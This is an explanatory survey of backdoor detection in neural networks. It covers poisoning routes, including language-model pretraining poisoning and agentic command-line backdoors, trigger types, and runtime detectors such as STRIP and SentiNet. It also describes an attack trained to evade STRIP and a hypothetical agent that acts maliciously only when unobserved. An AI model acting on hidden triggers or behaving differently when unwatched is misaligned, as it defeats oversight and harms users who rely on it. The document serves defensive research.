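# Detecting backdoors in neural networks: runtime input checks, trigger reconstruction and classifiers trained on models

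## What a backdoored network does and what a detector must decide

A backdoor (or trojan) in a neural network is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern or condition that an attacker chose in advance. On all other inputs, the network behaves like one without a backdoor. Backdoor detection means looking for such behaviour without knowing the trigger. Researchers began working on it in the late 2010s, first for image classifiers and then for language models. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a multi-year programme on it called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's final results.

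A backdoored classifier might sort photographs from a car's camera into stop signs, speed limit signs and warning signs. It does well on ordinary photographs, but if someone puts a small yellow sticker on any sign, it outputs "speed limit". The sticker is the trigger, "speed limit" is the target, and a photograph without the sticker is a clean input. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which the model outputs the target.

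Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a network to misclassify US stop signs bearing a yellow square. It averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images of US signs, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor, so a buyer who tested it on held-out clean photographs would have had no reason to reject it. But it classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed limit signs. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the backdoored network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. A second backdoored network, with a picture of a flower as its trigger, scored slightly higher on clean images than the network without a backdoor.

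### How the behaviour gets into the weights

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights and biases, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a bias and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation. The last layer produces one raw score per label, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If a stop sign yields logits of 4 for "stop", 2 for "speed limit" and 1 for "warning", the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. If a sticker raises the "speed limit" logit to 8 and leaves the others unchanged, the probability of "speed limit" rises to 98%.

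Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels in the training data. Gradient descent calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, changes the weights slightly in that direction, and repeats. Language models are trained the same way, with the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the label.

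Gradient descent treats correct and falsified labels the same way. If some training photographs show signs with a sticker under the label "speed limit", the network learns weights that tie the sticker to that label, because they lower the loss. In their traffic sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. These neurons were in the last convolutional layer, which is the last of the layers that scan the image for local features. A defender who can inspect the network may hope to find similar traces, but an attacker need not leave such clear ones.

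An attacker can plant a backdoor in several ways. Someone who supplies part of the training data can poison it by adding examples that pair the trigger with the target. A company that trains a network for a customer controls the whole procedure and can return any weights that pass the customer's accuracy check. An attacker can also upload an altered model to an online repository for others to download and adapt. Adapting the model does not reliably remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored US sign classifier on clean Swedish signs, the result scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. A network adapted from one without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. Reese and colleagues add a rarer method, in which the attacker alters the architecture itself, for instance by substituting a malicious activation function.

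Poisoned training data is the most important route for backdooring language models, because developers train them on text from the public web. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that text, which would be an implausible amount for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It did not work with 100 documents, but it worked with 250 at every model size. Success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents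 rather than their share of the training data, which was only 0.00016% of the tokens for the largest model with 250 documents.

Gibberish is a mild harm, and a 13-billion-parameter model is now small. Anthropic writes in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern extends to larger models or more harmful behaviour. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since tested a more harmful behaviour in a model that operates a computer's command line. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then trained the model further on entirely clean data. The 4-billion-parameter version still issued the attacker's command in response to the trigger, at a rate that depends on the trigger and the scoring method. Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt produced the command, which happened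 on 92.7% of prompts with one trigger and 10.5% with another. The poisoned models performed about as well as unpoisoned ones on clean tasks, so capability tests did not reveal the backdoor.

### Kinds of trigger

The sticker that works on any sign is an input-agnostic trigger, which sends nearly every input to the target regardless of its true class. Most attacks in the early literature use this kind of trigger, and Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *Demon in the Variant* that it tends to arise even with little effort from the attacker. They poisoned a traffic sign dataset with triggered images from a single class, which made up 0.5% of the training set. The trained network then sent 54.6% of triggered images from all classes to the target. With ten times as many poisoned images, drawn from ten classes, the figure rose to 95.8%. Even random pictures that belonged to no class went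 to the target at least 98.7% of the time when they carried the trigger. Tang and colleagues concluded that the network recognises the trigger separately from the sign, and that the trigger then outweighs the sign in the classification.

Much of the detection literature relies on the trigger dominating the rest of the input. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends other images into an input and flags the input if the prediction doesn't change. Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign a given label to every image. Both have a good chance of detecting the sticker, but an attacker can choose a trigger that dominates less.

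A source-specific trigger works only on inputs from classes the attacker selected. For example, a sticker might make the network read stop signs as speed limit signs but leave its reading of warning signs unchanged. The network has to use the sticker and the sign together, so its internal representation of a triggered image is much closer to that of a normal image than it would be with a trigger that works on every class. In one network that Tang and colleagues trained, the trigger made the network classify 97% of images from the chosen class as the target class, but only 12.1% of images from other classes. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes most countermeasures as ineffective against source-specific backdoors.

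In an all-to-all backdoor, the trigger shifts every class to a different one. A sticker might turn stop signs into speed limit signs, speed limit signs into warning signs and warning signs into stop signs. Gu and colleagues trained a network to read each handwritten digit as the next one up when the trigger was present, and it gave the shifted answer on more than 99% of triggered images. An all-to-all backdoor therefore has no single target label for a detector to look for.

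Triggers also differ in form. An input-dependent trigger changes from one input to the next, so the marks that work on one photograph do nothing on another, and a defender cannot reconstruct a single pattern that explains the model's behaviour. A feature-space trigger is a property of the whole input, such as a colour filter over a photograph or a writing style in text, so there is no patch to find or cut out. Reese and colleagues describe a related type, the semantic trigger, where the attacker does not modify the input and relies on something that occurs naturally, such as a red car in the picture. They also describe a language model agent that acts maliciously only when it infers from context that no human is watching. Because that inference is the trigger, a search for a suspicious string would find nothing.

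These properties can be combined. For example, a colour filter can be source-specific, and an all-to-all backdoor can use a plain sticker. So when a paper reports a high detection rate, readers need to know which combination was tested.

### Backdoors and adversarial examples

An attacker can also fool a normally trained network with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that the model misclassifies them. Gu and colleagues mention work in which other researchers computed sticker patterns that made such a network misread a stop sign. The maker of an adversarial example takes the model as given and must search for a perturbation that works on it, whereas the maker of a backdoor picks a convenient trigger first and shapes the model to respond to it, which requires some control over the data, the training or the weights. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) make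 roughly this distinction in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. Being able to choose the trigger is useful in physical settings, because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a camera may miss a perturbation of a few faint pixels, while a large, plain trigger survives changes of distance, angle and light.

A defender may struggle to tell a planted backdoor from a weakness that arose without an attacker. Researchers have found universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network with no backdoor on many different images. TrojAI called a similar problem the "natural trojan". For example, a model whose training images show cows only on grass may learn grass as a shortcut for "cow", and an attacker could exploit that shortcut as if someone had planted it. A scanner that finds a pattern which reliably flips a model's output has found a weakness,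 but has not shown that anyone planted it. Papers differ on whether to count such a finding as a false alarm.

### Three questions a defender can ask

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) sorts detectors by whether they check a dataset, a model or a single input. Different people make these checks, at different times and with access to different things.

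| Question | Who asks it | What it requires | What many methods also require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this dataset poisoned? | A developer training on other people's data | The training data and a network trained on it | Access to inner activations; a guess at the largest plausible share of poison |
| Is this model backdoored? | Someone about to deploy a model from elsewhere | The model's outputs or its weights, depending on the method | A small set of clean data; sometimes trusted reference models |
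| Does this input carry a trigger? | The operator of a running model | The input and the model's outputs | Clean inputs for setting the alarm threshold; sometimes activations |

With black-box access, the defender can only submit inputs and see outputs, which in Xu and colleagues' definition include the probability of every class. White-box access adds the weights and activations. A reference model known to be clean is harder to obtain, since a defender who had a good one for the task might simply use it. Meta-classifiers, which learn from examples to tell clean models from backdoored ones, partly avoid this problem. Xu and colleagues do so by training their example models on a small clean dataset and accepting that these may perform much worse than the suspect model.

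Only someone who has the training dataset can check it for poisoned examples. Two influential methods for doing so date from 2018. Chen and colleagues train a network on the suspect data, collect the last hidden layer's activations for all examples with a given label, and split them into two clusters. Clean classes tend to divide about evenly, whereas in a poisoned class the poisoned examples form a smaller cluster. The method needs no trusted data. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, find the direction in which a class's representations vary most, score each example by its squared distance from the mean along that direction, delete the highest scorers and retrain. They need an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples to know how many to delete. Both methods assume that the network's representations of poisoned examples are separable from those of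 clean ones, which is not always true. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the spectral method found no poisoned images for most pairs of classes, even with the poisoned class specified in advance. Researchers still tune the spectral method for new uses, such as models of program code in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025).

Neither method can help someone who downloads a finished model, and an attacker who edits the weights directly leaves nothing in the data to find. TrojAI concentrated on the model because many organisations take models from vendors or repositories and never see the training set. Judging a model is difficult because the defender must decide whether it has hidden behaviour without an example of that behaviour. An input-level detector does eventually receive an example, but only when the attack is under way, and it has to judge every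 clean input that arrives before then.

### Error rates, and what an alarm is worth

For a detector that checks inputs, the false rejection rate is the share of clean inputs it flags, and the false acceptance rate is the share of triggered inputs it lets pass. Moving the alarm threshold to lower one rate raises the other. Gao and colleagues set the false rejection rate first, typically at 1%, and report the resulting false acceptance rate. At 1%, a detector that checks a million clean photographs a day would flag 10,000 of them.

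Many model-level papers instead report a single number, the AUC, which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC is convenient for comparing detectors because it does not depend on a threshold. However, a user still has to choose a threshold, and two detectors with the same AUC can perform quite differently at the strict thresholds where false alarms are few.

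The false-alarm rate a scanner needs depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose a scanner catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and a repository holds 100,000 models, of which 1 in 1,000 has a backdoor. The scanner flags 95 of the 100 backdoored models and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 2% of its 5,090 alarms are correct. On a test set in which half the models had backdoors, 95% of its alarms would be correct.

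The scanner would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1% for half of its alarms in the repository to be correct. Running a second scanner with the same error rates on only the flagged models would raise the share of correct alarms to roughly 27%, if the two scanners' errors were independent. They would probably not be independent if both scanners react to the same natural shortcut in a clean model.

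Nobody knows what share of models are backdoored. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's detectors found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems when run on models from public repositories, and that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". This is some evidence that backdoors are rare, but it is limited because the detectors are known to miss certain kinds of trigger. If fewer than 1 in 1,000 models are backdoored, the share of correct alarms falls below 2%.

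A clean result from the same scanner is more reliable, provided the scanner does catch 95% of backdoored models. In that case, 5 of the 94,910 models it passes have backdoors, or about 1 in 19,000. But the 95% rate holds only for the kinds of trigger used to measure it, and an attacker who knows which kinds those are will use another.

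## STRIP: blending other images into each input and measuring the model's uncertainty

STRIP (short for "strong intentional perturbation") looks for input-agnostic triggers, which force the network to output the attacker's target whatever the rest of the image shows. The model's operator blends various other pictures into each incoming image. A clean image becomes harder to recognise, so the network's predictions become less certain or change from one blend to the next. If the image carries a trigger that survives the blending, the network keeps outputting the target.

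Gao and colleagues illustrate the idea with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained a network to classify any digit as a 7 if it had a small square in the bottom-right corner. When they blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the predicted digit varied. When they added the square to the same 8, the network predicted 7 for all four blends. They then blended 1,000 random digits into each of several inputs. The predictions again varied for the clean inputs and were always 7 for the inputs with the square.

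STRIP works with black-box access and a small set of clean images, without a reference model. It needs the model's probability for every class, so a service that returns only the top label does not give enough information.

### From blended copies to a single score

For each incoming image, STRIP draws *N* clean images at random from the held-out set. It blends each one with a copy of the incoming image, taking a weighted sum of the two pictures' pixels, and runs the *N* blended copies through the network. For copy number *n*, it then computes the Shannon entropy of the output probabilities:

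*H*ₙ = −Σ *p* · log₂ *p*

The sum runs over all classes, and *p* is the probability that the network gives to each. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when the network puts all the probability on one class and largest when it spreads the probability evenly, which gives 2 bits for four classes and 3.32 bits for ten. The score of the incoming image is the average of *H*ₙ over the *N* copies. STRIP flags the image if this score is at or below a boundary.

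Suppose a network with four classes gives a blended copy the probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The first class contributes about 0.04 bits and each of the others about 0.07, so the entropy is about 0.24 bits. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give an entropy of about 1.85 bits. STRIP gives an image a low score and probably flags it if most of its blended copies resemble the first case, and passes it if they resemble the second.

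The STRIP score is the average entropy of the network's predictions for the blended copies. It does not depend on whether the copies get the same label, although Gao and colleagues describe it as the randomness of the predicted classes. Suppose the network assigns four blended copies of a clean image to four different classes, each with a probability of 0.97. Each copy has an entropy of 0.24 bits, so the average is also 0.24 bits. A triggered image whose four copies all go to the target class with a probability of 0.97 gets the same score, even though the labels clearly distinguish the two images. Averaging the probabilities over the copies before taking the entropy would give 2 bits for the clean image and 0.24 for the triggered one. The published score therefore works only if blending makes the network uncertain about clean images.

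### A boundary from clean inputs alone

The operator has no triggered inputs, so cannot see how low their scores fall. The operator therefore scores a set of clean images, fits a normal distribution to the scores, chooses a tolerable false rejection rate and places the boundary at the matching percentile.

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the clean scores for one backdoored network had a mean of 0.97 bits and a standard deviation of 0.30. In a normal distribution, 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so the 1% boundary is 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30, or about 0.27 bits. Gao and colleagues give 0.28, presumably from unrounded figures. The boundary depends on the model, so an operator who installs a new model has to measure the clean scores again.

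The normal fit causes problems when clean scores lie close to zero, because the fitted distribution extends below zero and entropy cannot be negative. For the MNIST network with the square trigger, the clean mean was 0.196 bits and the standard deviation 0.074. A false rejection rate of 0.05% would put the boundary below zero, and STRIP would then never flag anything. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by sorting the clean scores from lowest to highest and choosing the boundary by rank. With 2,000 clean inputs and a false rejection rate of 1%, the boundary is the 20th lowest score.

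### Results on image classifiers

The original experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes. For each combination of dataset and trigger, Gao and colleagues scored 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images, with *N* = 100. The table gives their results at a false rejection rate of 1%.

| Dataset and trigger | Mean clean score (bits) | Boundary (bits) | False acceptance rate |
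|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST, heart shape | 0.189 | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% |
| GTSRB, small trigger | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0% |

The abstract claims an overall false acceptance rate of less than 1% at this setting, which is true of the average of the five rows (0.37%). But the body of the paper says that a false rejection rate of 1% always keeps false acceptance below 1%, and the result for the MNIST square trigger contradicts this. To get false acceptance below 1% for that trigger, the operator has to reject 3% of clean digits, which lowers it to 0.75%.

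The low clean scores on MNIST are probably part of the reason. An average of 0.196 bits means the network was fairly confident about most blended clean digits, so triggered digits could not score much lower. On CIFAR-10 the gap was very large. With the small trigger, the lowest score among the clean images was 0.029 bits and the highest among the triggered images was less than 0.00000001.

Gao and colleagues also report 0% error rates for both clean and triggered images on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. They set the boundary at the lowest clean score, so no clean test image could fall below it, though a new clean image could. The 0% error rate for triggered images is more informative, but a true false acceptance rate of about 0.15% could still produce no misses in 2,000 images.

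STRIP was slightly less accurate on a shallower network. On a backdoored CIFAR-10 network with two convolutional layers, which classified about 70% of clean images correctly, it missed 0.6% of triggered images at a false rejection rate of 1%. Many of the missed images also failed as attacks, because the network did not assign them to the target class.

The second paper repeated the image tests with deeper networks and took the blending pictures from an unrelated dataset. Traffic signs were blended into CIFAR-10 photographs and CIFAR-10 photographs into traffic signs, and no triggered image passed. An operator may therefore use almost any pictures for blending, though setting the boundary still takes clean inputs of the right kind. STRIP did worse on a traffic sign network that other researchers had backdoored and published, with a white square of 2 × 2 pixels as its trigger. Gao and colleagues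 measured a false acceptance rate of 7.30% at 3% false rejection and 5.95% at 5%, although their abstract says that error rates of 0% are always achievable for images. They point out that the attack success rate on this network was only 97.44%, compared with 100% for the image networks they had trained themselves. They argue that STRIP detects stronger backdoors more easily, and that an attacker who weakens a backdoor gives up much of the reason for planting it.

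STRIP performs *N* extra classifications for every incoming image, so its speed depends on *N*. Gao and colleagues suggest raising *N* until the standard deviation of the scores for clean images stops changing much, which requires no triggered images. On GTSRB, 10 copies were enough to separate clean from triggered inputs completely. Blending the copies took 0.1 milliseconds and classifying them took 6.025, on top of the 4.63 milliseconds needed to classify the original image. Each image therefore takes more than twice as long if the steps run one after another, but the network can process the copies in parallel.

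### Large, faint and multiple triggers

Some detectors, including SentiNet, lose accuracy as triggers get larger. SentiNet cuts out a suspicious region of the image and pastes it onto others, whereas STRIP does not look for a region. Gao and colleagues tested STRIP with a trigger that covered entire CIFAR-10 images, a picture of Hello Kitty at 70% transparency. The highest score for a triggered image (0.0024 bits) was still below the lowest for a clean one (0.0035 bits), though only by about 0.001 bits.

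STRIP can detect faint triggers, although they should be harder to detect because blending weakens the trigger as well as the rest of the image. Gao and colleagues trained five CIFAR-10 networks on the same small trigger at transparencies from 50% to 90%. At a false rejection rate of 0.5%, STRIP missed none of the triggered images at transparencies up to 80% and 0.10% of them at 90%, where the trigger is almost invisible.

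*Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) reports less favourable results for STRIP. The method caught 96.32% of triggered images on CIFAR-10, but 73.95% on GTSRB and only 63.40% on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. The paper attributes the misses to faint triggers that are lost when another picture is blended over them, so that the triggered image scores like a clean one. The CIFAR-10 result is fairly close to that of Gao and colleagues, but the other two suggest that their transparency test, which used one trigger on one dataset, was too narrow to settle whether STRIP can detect faint triggers.

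Putting several triggers in one network made almost no difference to STRIP's performance. Gao and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 network ten triggers, each targeting a different class. At a false rejection rate of 0.5%, the highest false acceptance rate for any trigger was 0.1%. When all ten triggers had the same target, STRIP separated clean from triggered images completely. One would expect these results because STRIP examines one input at a time, and the other triggers are absent from that input.

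### Triggers that need the right kind of image

STRIP assumes that a trigger still works after blending, but a source-specific trigger also depends on the object in the original image. Blending in another image obscures that object, so the trigger may stop working and the model's output can become as uncertain as it is for a clean image.

Gao and colleagues tested such a backdoor on CIFAR-10, although it lay outside their stated threat model. The trigger was meant to make the network classify images from seven of the ten classes, from aeroplanes to frogs, as "horse". It succeeded on 98.20% of images from those classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The clean and triggered scores still had visibly different distributions, and images with extremely low scores were more likely to carry the trigger. An operator who had some triggered images could exploit that difference. Gao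 and colleagues concede that STRIP appears to be ineffective without such images, and they leave the problem to future work.

Their test was also mild. Seven of the ten classes were source classes, so about 70% of the pictures that STRIP blended in came from classes on which the trigger works. A backdoor with a single source class departs further from STRIP's premise, and STRIP performed much worse on such backdoors in later tests.

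### An attack aimed at the score

Gao and colleagues also tested an attack by someone who knows how STRIP works. They trained a CIFAR-10 network so that its predictions were as uncertain for blended triggered images as for blended clean ones. The attack success rate was 99.95%, and accuracy on clean images was 86.61%, close to that of their other backdoored networks. The distributions of scores for clean and triggered images became similar, so no boundary could separate the two.

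The network could still be detected from its scores on clean images. These were always above 3.0 bits, near the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, whereas a network with the same trigger but no such training had averaged 1.11. The scores also no longer followed a normal distribution. The researchers saw the same abnormality on GTSRB. An operator would notice it when scoring clean images before deployment, which is already required to set the boundary.

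This is a weaker defence than the original test because the operator learns that something is wrong with the model but not which inputs carry the trigger. The operator also needs some idea of what scores are normal for that kind of network and data. Scores near the theoretical maximum are suspicious without any comparison, but an adaptive attack that left clean inputs with ordinary scores would not stand out. Gao and colleagues tested only one adaptive attack.

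### Text and sound

The second paper extends the method to text and audio under the name STRIP-ViTA (vision, text and audio). The scoring stays the same, but the operator has to disturb the input differently, because sentences can't be added together like images. For text, Gao and colleagues replace 70% of the words, at random positions, with words from a held-out text. They choose the replacement words by TF-IDF, a standard score that favours words that are frequent in one document and rare in others.

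They tested this on a network that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and on another that sorted consumer complaints about financial products into ten categories. The triggers were seven words for the reviews and ten for the complaints, each at a fixed position. At a false rejection rate of 3%, STRIP initially missed 10.3% of triggered reviews. Taking the replacement words only from reviews of the opposite sentiment cut this to 2.05%, probably because words from a review of the same sentiment do little to change how a clean review is classified.

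On the complaints, STRIP let through 3.5% of triggered inputs when the classifier was an LSTM, which reads text in sequence, and 0.15% when it was a convolutional network. The abstract's average of 1.1% for text includes only the review network and the convolutional complaint network. The average across all three networks is 1.9%.

STRIP could not use false rejection rates as low for text as for images. When Gao and colleagues lowered the rate to 1%, STRIP missed 7.10% of triggered inputs on the review network and 19.6% and 6.10% on the two complaint networks. They also gave one complaint network ten triggers with ten different targets. At low false rejection rates, the false acceptance rate was very high for some triggers, because a few clean complaints had extremely low scores and this lowered the detection threshold. At a 5% false rejection rate, the false acceptance rate fell below 3%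 for every trigger.

Replacing 70% of the words also removes most of the trigger. A blended copy of a review keeps on average only two of the seven trigger words, so the network must have been reacting to fragments. A one-word trigger would disappear from about 70% of the copies, so STRIP should have difficulty detecting it. Gao and colleagues varied the trigger length from 1 to 15 words and found that false acceptance fell as triggers grew longer. They attribute this to the strength of the attack, which succeeded 69.86% of the time with one word and more than 97% of the time with any longer trigger. The data fit both their explanation and the loss of trigger words during blending.

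Sound can be blended more like images, since two recordings can play at once. STRIP-ViTA mixed other recordings into each input to two networks that recognised spoken digits. The trigger was a burst of random noise. At a false rejection rate of 3%, false acceptance was 5.30% for the network that worked on the sound wave and 5.45% for the one that worked on a spectrogram, a picture of the frequencies over time. Leaving out the accepted recordings that failed to activate the backdoor, and so posed no danger, lowers the first figure to 3.55% and does not change the second. The abstract gives 3.55% as the average for audio, but that is the result for the first network alone. The average of the two corrected figures is 4.5%.

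The extra time varied widely. With 20 copies, the check took 49.33 milliseconds for a film review that the network normally classified in 11.77, and 117.8 milliseconds for a complaint that normally took 83.56. For speech, the check took 2.56 milliseconds with 10 copies, compared with 1.58 for normal classification.

A recent test on speaker recognition supports the audio result for the kind of trigger that STRIP assumes. In *STEP* (2026), which proposes a rival audio detector, STRIP had an AUC of 0.9997 for an added sine tone and 1.00 for an added natural sound. The new detector had the lowest error rate on every one of the seven attacks except the natural sound, where STRIP's error rate was lower.

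### Later comparisons on image models

STRIP is now a standard baseline, and papers on new detectors often report its results on attacks developed after 2019. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on nine attacks with ResNet-18, a common image network. Its average AUC was 0.69 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on GTSRB. The table shows six of the nine attacks.

| Attack | Trigger | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, GTSRB |
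|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small white square | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| Blend | Faint pattern mixed into the image | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| IAD | Different pattern for each input | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| WaNet | Slight warping of the whole image | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| TaCT | Source-specific | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| SSDT | Source-specific and different for each input | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The source-specific attacks reduced STRIP to chance or slightly below it, as the premise predicts. STRIP's detection of IAD is more surprising, because IAD's trigger changes from one image to the next. But STRIP works without learning what the trigger looks like, as long as the trigger in the current image outweighs the pictures blended over it. An input-dependent trigger can do that as well as a fixed one.

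STRIP fails against WaNet for a different reason. WaNet subtly distorts the image rather than adding an object to it, and blending in undistorted images probably hides the distortion. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that STRIP flagged 10.5% of WaNet images and 33.2% of clean ones on CIFAR-10, so a flag was evidence that the image was clean.

Lin and colleagues used the detectors to screen training data rather than inputs to a running model, and they made the classes unequal in size, as they often are in practice. When nine of the ten classes were half the size of the tenth, STRIP caught 90.2% of BadNets images at a false-alarm rate of 18.9%, already far worse than the original results. When those nine classes were one hundredth the size of the tenth, it caught 49.5% at a false-alarm rate of 22.4%. It caught no images in either setting from Narcissus, an attack that leaves the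 labels of the poisoned images correct. Lin and colleagues attribute the decline of many detectors on unequal classes to the largest class dominating their thresholds and statistics.

The figures for BadNets, the simplest attack, vary widely. *NCCR* (2025) gives STRIP a score of 0.99 out of 1 on CIFAR-10, where Le and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.64. Differences in the trigger, the network and the blending strength could all contribute. These comparisons also come from researchers promoting other detectors, who have little reason to tune STRIP carefully, although Lin and colleagues say they used the recommended settings and, where available, official implementations. The results agree better on triggers that spread over the whole image. *NCCR* gives scores between 0.63 and 0.74 for three such attacks on both datasets, well below its BadNets scores.

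The same divide appears in agents that operate software by looking at the screen. *IDEA* (2026) adapts STRIP to such agents and sets the detection threshold to give a 1% false-alarm rate on 1,000 clean steps. STRIP caught 93.7% of the steps in which the trigger was a patch on the screen, with 1.1% false alarms. For each of the other trigger families tested, including pop-up windows, it caught at most 16.9% of the steps.

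## Other runtime signals in image classifiers

When blending stops a trigger from working, the triggered image may still be detectable in other ways. It may contain a region that changes the label of other images too, keep its label after changes that would alter a clean image's label, or produce unusual activations inside the network.

### The region that decides the label

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) tests for triggers that occupy a small part of the image and work on any image. It finds the region that most influenced the prediction, pastes it onto clean images and counts how many switch to the same label.

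SentiNet finds the region with Grad-CAM, a technique for showing which parts of an image a network's answer depends on. The late layers of a convolutional network produce feature maps, coarse grids that each record where one learned feature appears in the image. For each map, Grad-CAM calculates how much the predicted label's logit would change if each activation rose slightly, and uses the average over the grid as the map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. SentiNet keeps the area where the resulting heatmap exceeds 15% of its maximum.

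In a face recognition network, the heatmap for the predicted label may highlight the person's face as well as the trigger. SentiNet therefore also cuts the image into segments, runs the network on each one and records the most confident labels other than the predicted one. It makes heatmaps for those labels and subtracts them from the predicted label's heatmap, which ideally leaves only the trigger.

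A large piece of an ordinary photograph would also change many labels by covering what is underneath. SentiNet checks for this by filling the same region with random noise and pasting that onto the clean images. If the network still classifies them confidently, the region covers too little to change many labels, so its content must have caused the changes. SentiNet takes both measurements for a set of clean images, fits a curve around them and flags any input that falls too far outside it.

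SentiNet needs white-box access, because Grad-CAM uses gradients and inner activations. Chou and colleagues used 100 clean test images in each experiment. On a backdoored face recognition network, SentiNet caught 365 of the 368 images whose trigger worked and wrongly flagged 1 of 400 clean images. It did worse on a traffic sign network with a flower as the trigger, which Chou and colleagues attribute to that network's coarser heatmaps. There it caught 114 of 134 successful attacks and wrongly flagged 19 of 145 clean signs.

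The reported average detection rate is 96.22%, with 95.36% of clean images passing. These averages count the face network twice, once for each of two kinds of noise, and include two results for adversarial patches on a network without a backdoor. For the two backdoored networks alone, with random noise, the average detection rate is about 92%, and about 93% of clean images pass.

Large triggers defeat SentiNet because of its noise test. A patch of noise as big as the trigger hides most of the clean image, so the network's confidence falls, as it does with a large piece of a harmless photograph. In tests with adversarial patches of different sizes and transparencies, those covering more than about 35% of the image could fall on the clean side of the curve and still fool the network 90% of the time.

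Chou and colleagues also optimised adversarial patches to fool the network without showing up on the heatmap. At the best balance between these aims, about 10% of attempts achieved both. But the patches targeted a normal network that the attacker couldn't alter. Someone who plants a backdoor can also shape the weights, so this test is weak evidence that SentiNet would withstand an adaptive backdoor attack.

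Input-dependent triggers are a more basic problem for SentiNet, because a region cut from one image has no effect on another. In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured SentiNet's F1 score, which combines the share of triggered images caught (recall) with the share of alarms that are correct (precision). On CIFAR-10, SentiNet scored 93.5% with fixed triggers and 0% with input-dependent ones. A source-specific trigger should cause a similar problem if few of the clean images come from the source classes. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that triggers that don't work on every image may require a different detection step.

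### Multiplying the pixel values

Source-specific triggers might be easier to detect with a test that leaves the object and the trigger together in the image. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, multiply every pixel value by the same number and cap the result at the maximum. They found that the label of a triggered image tends to survive this, whereas the label of a clean image often changes. The score is

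score = (scaled copies that keep the original label) ÷ (all scaled copies)

With multipliers of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, an image that keeps its label in four of the five copies scores 0.8. SCALE-UP flags an image if its score exceeds a chosen threshold.

The method needs only the model's top label, so it works on services that do not return probabilities. Its basic version needs no clean data. A second version uses clean images, 100 per class in the main experiments, to correct for classes whose clean images tend to keep their labels. This correction raised the average AUC over six attacks only slightly, from 0.928 to 0.933 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.905 to 0.909 on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes.

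STRIP averaged 0.758 and 0.745 in the same tests. It was slightly better on the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, scoring 0.989 compared with 0.971 for the basic SCALE-UP. But it did no better than chance on WaNet and on ISSBA, which adds faint noise that differs from one image to the next. SCALE-UP scored 0.918 and 0.945 on these. For a source-specific trigger, SCALE-UP scored 0.971 on CIFAR-10 and 0.936 on Tiny ImageNet, the same as for the ordinary BadNets trigger, while STRIP scored 0.617 and 0.601. SCALE-UP's AUC on Tiny ImageNet stayed above 0.93 for every patch size tested.

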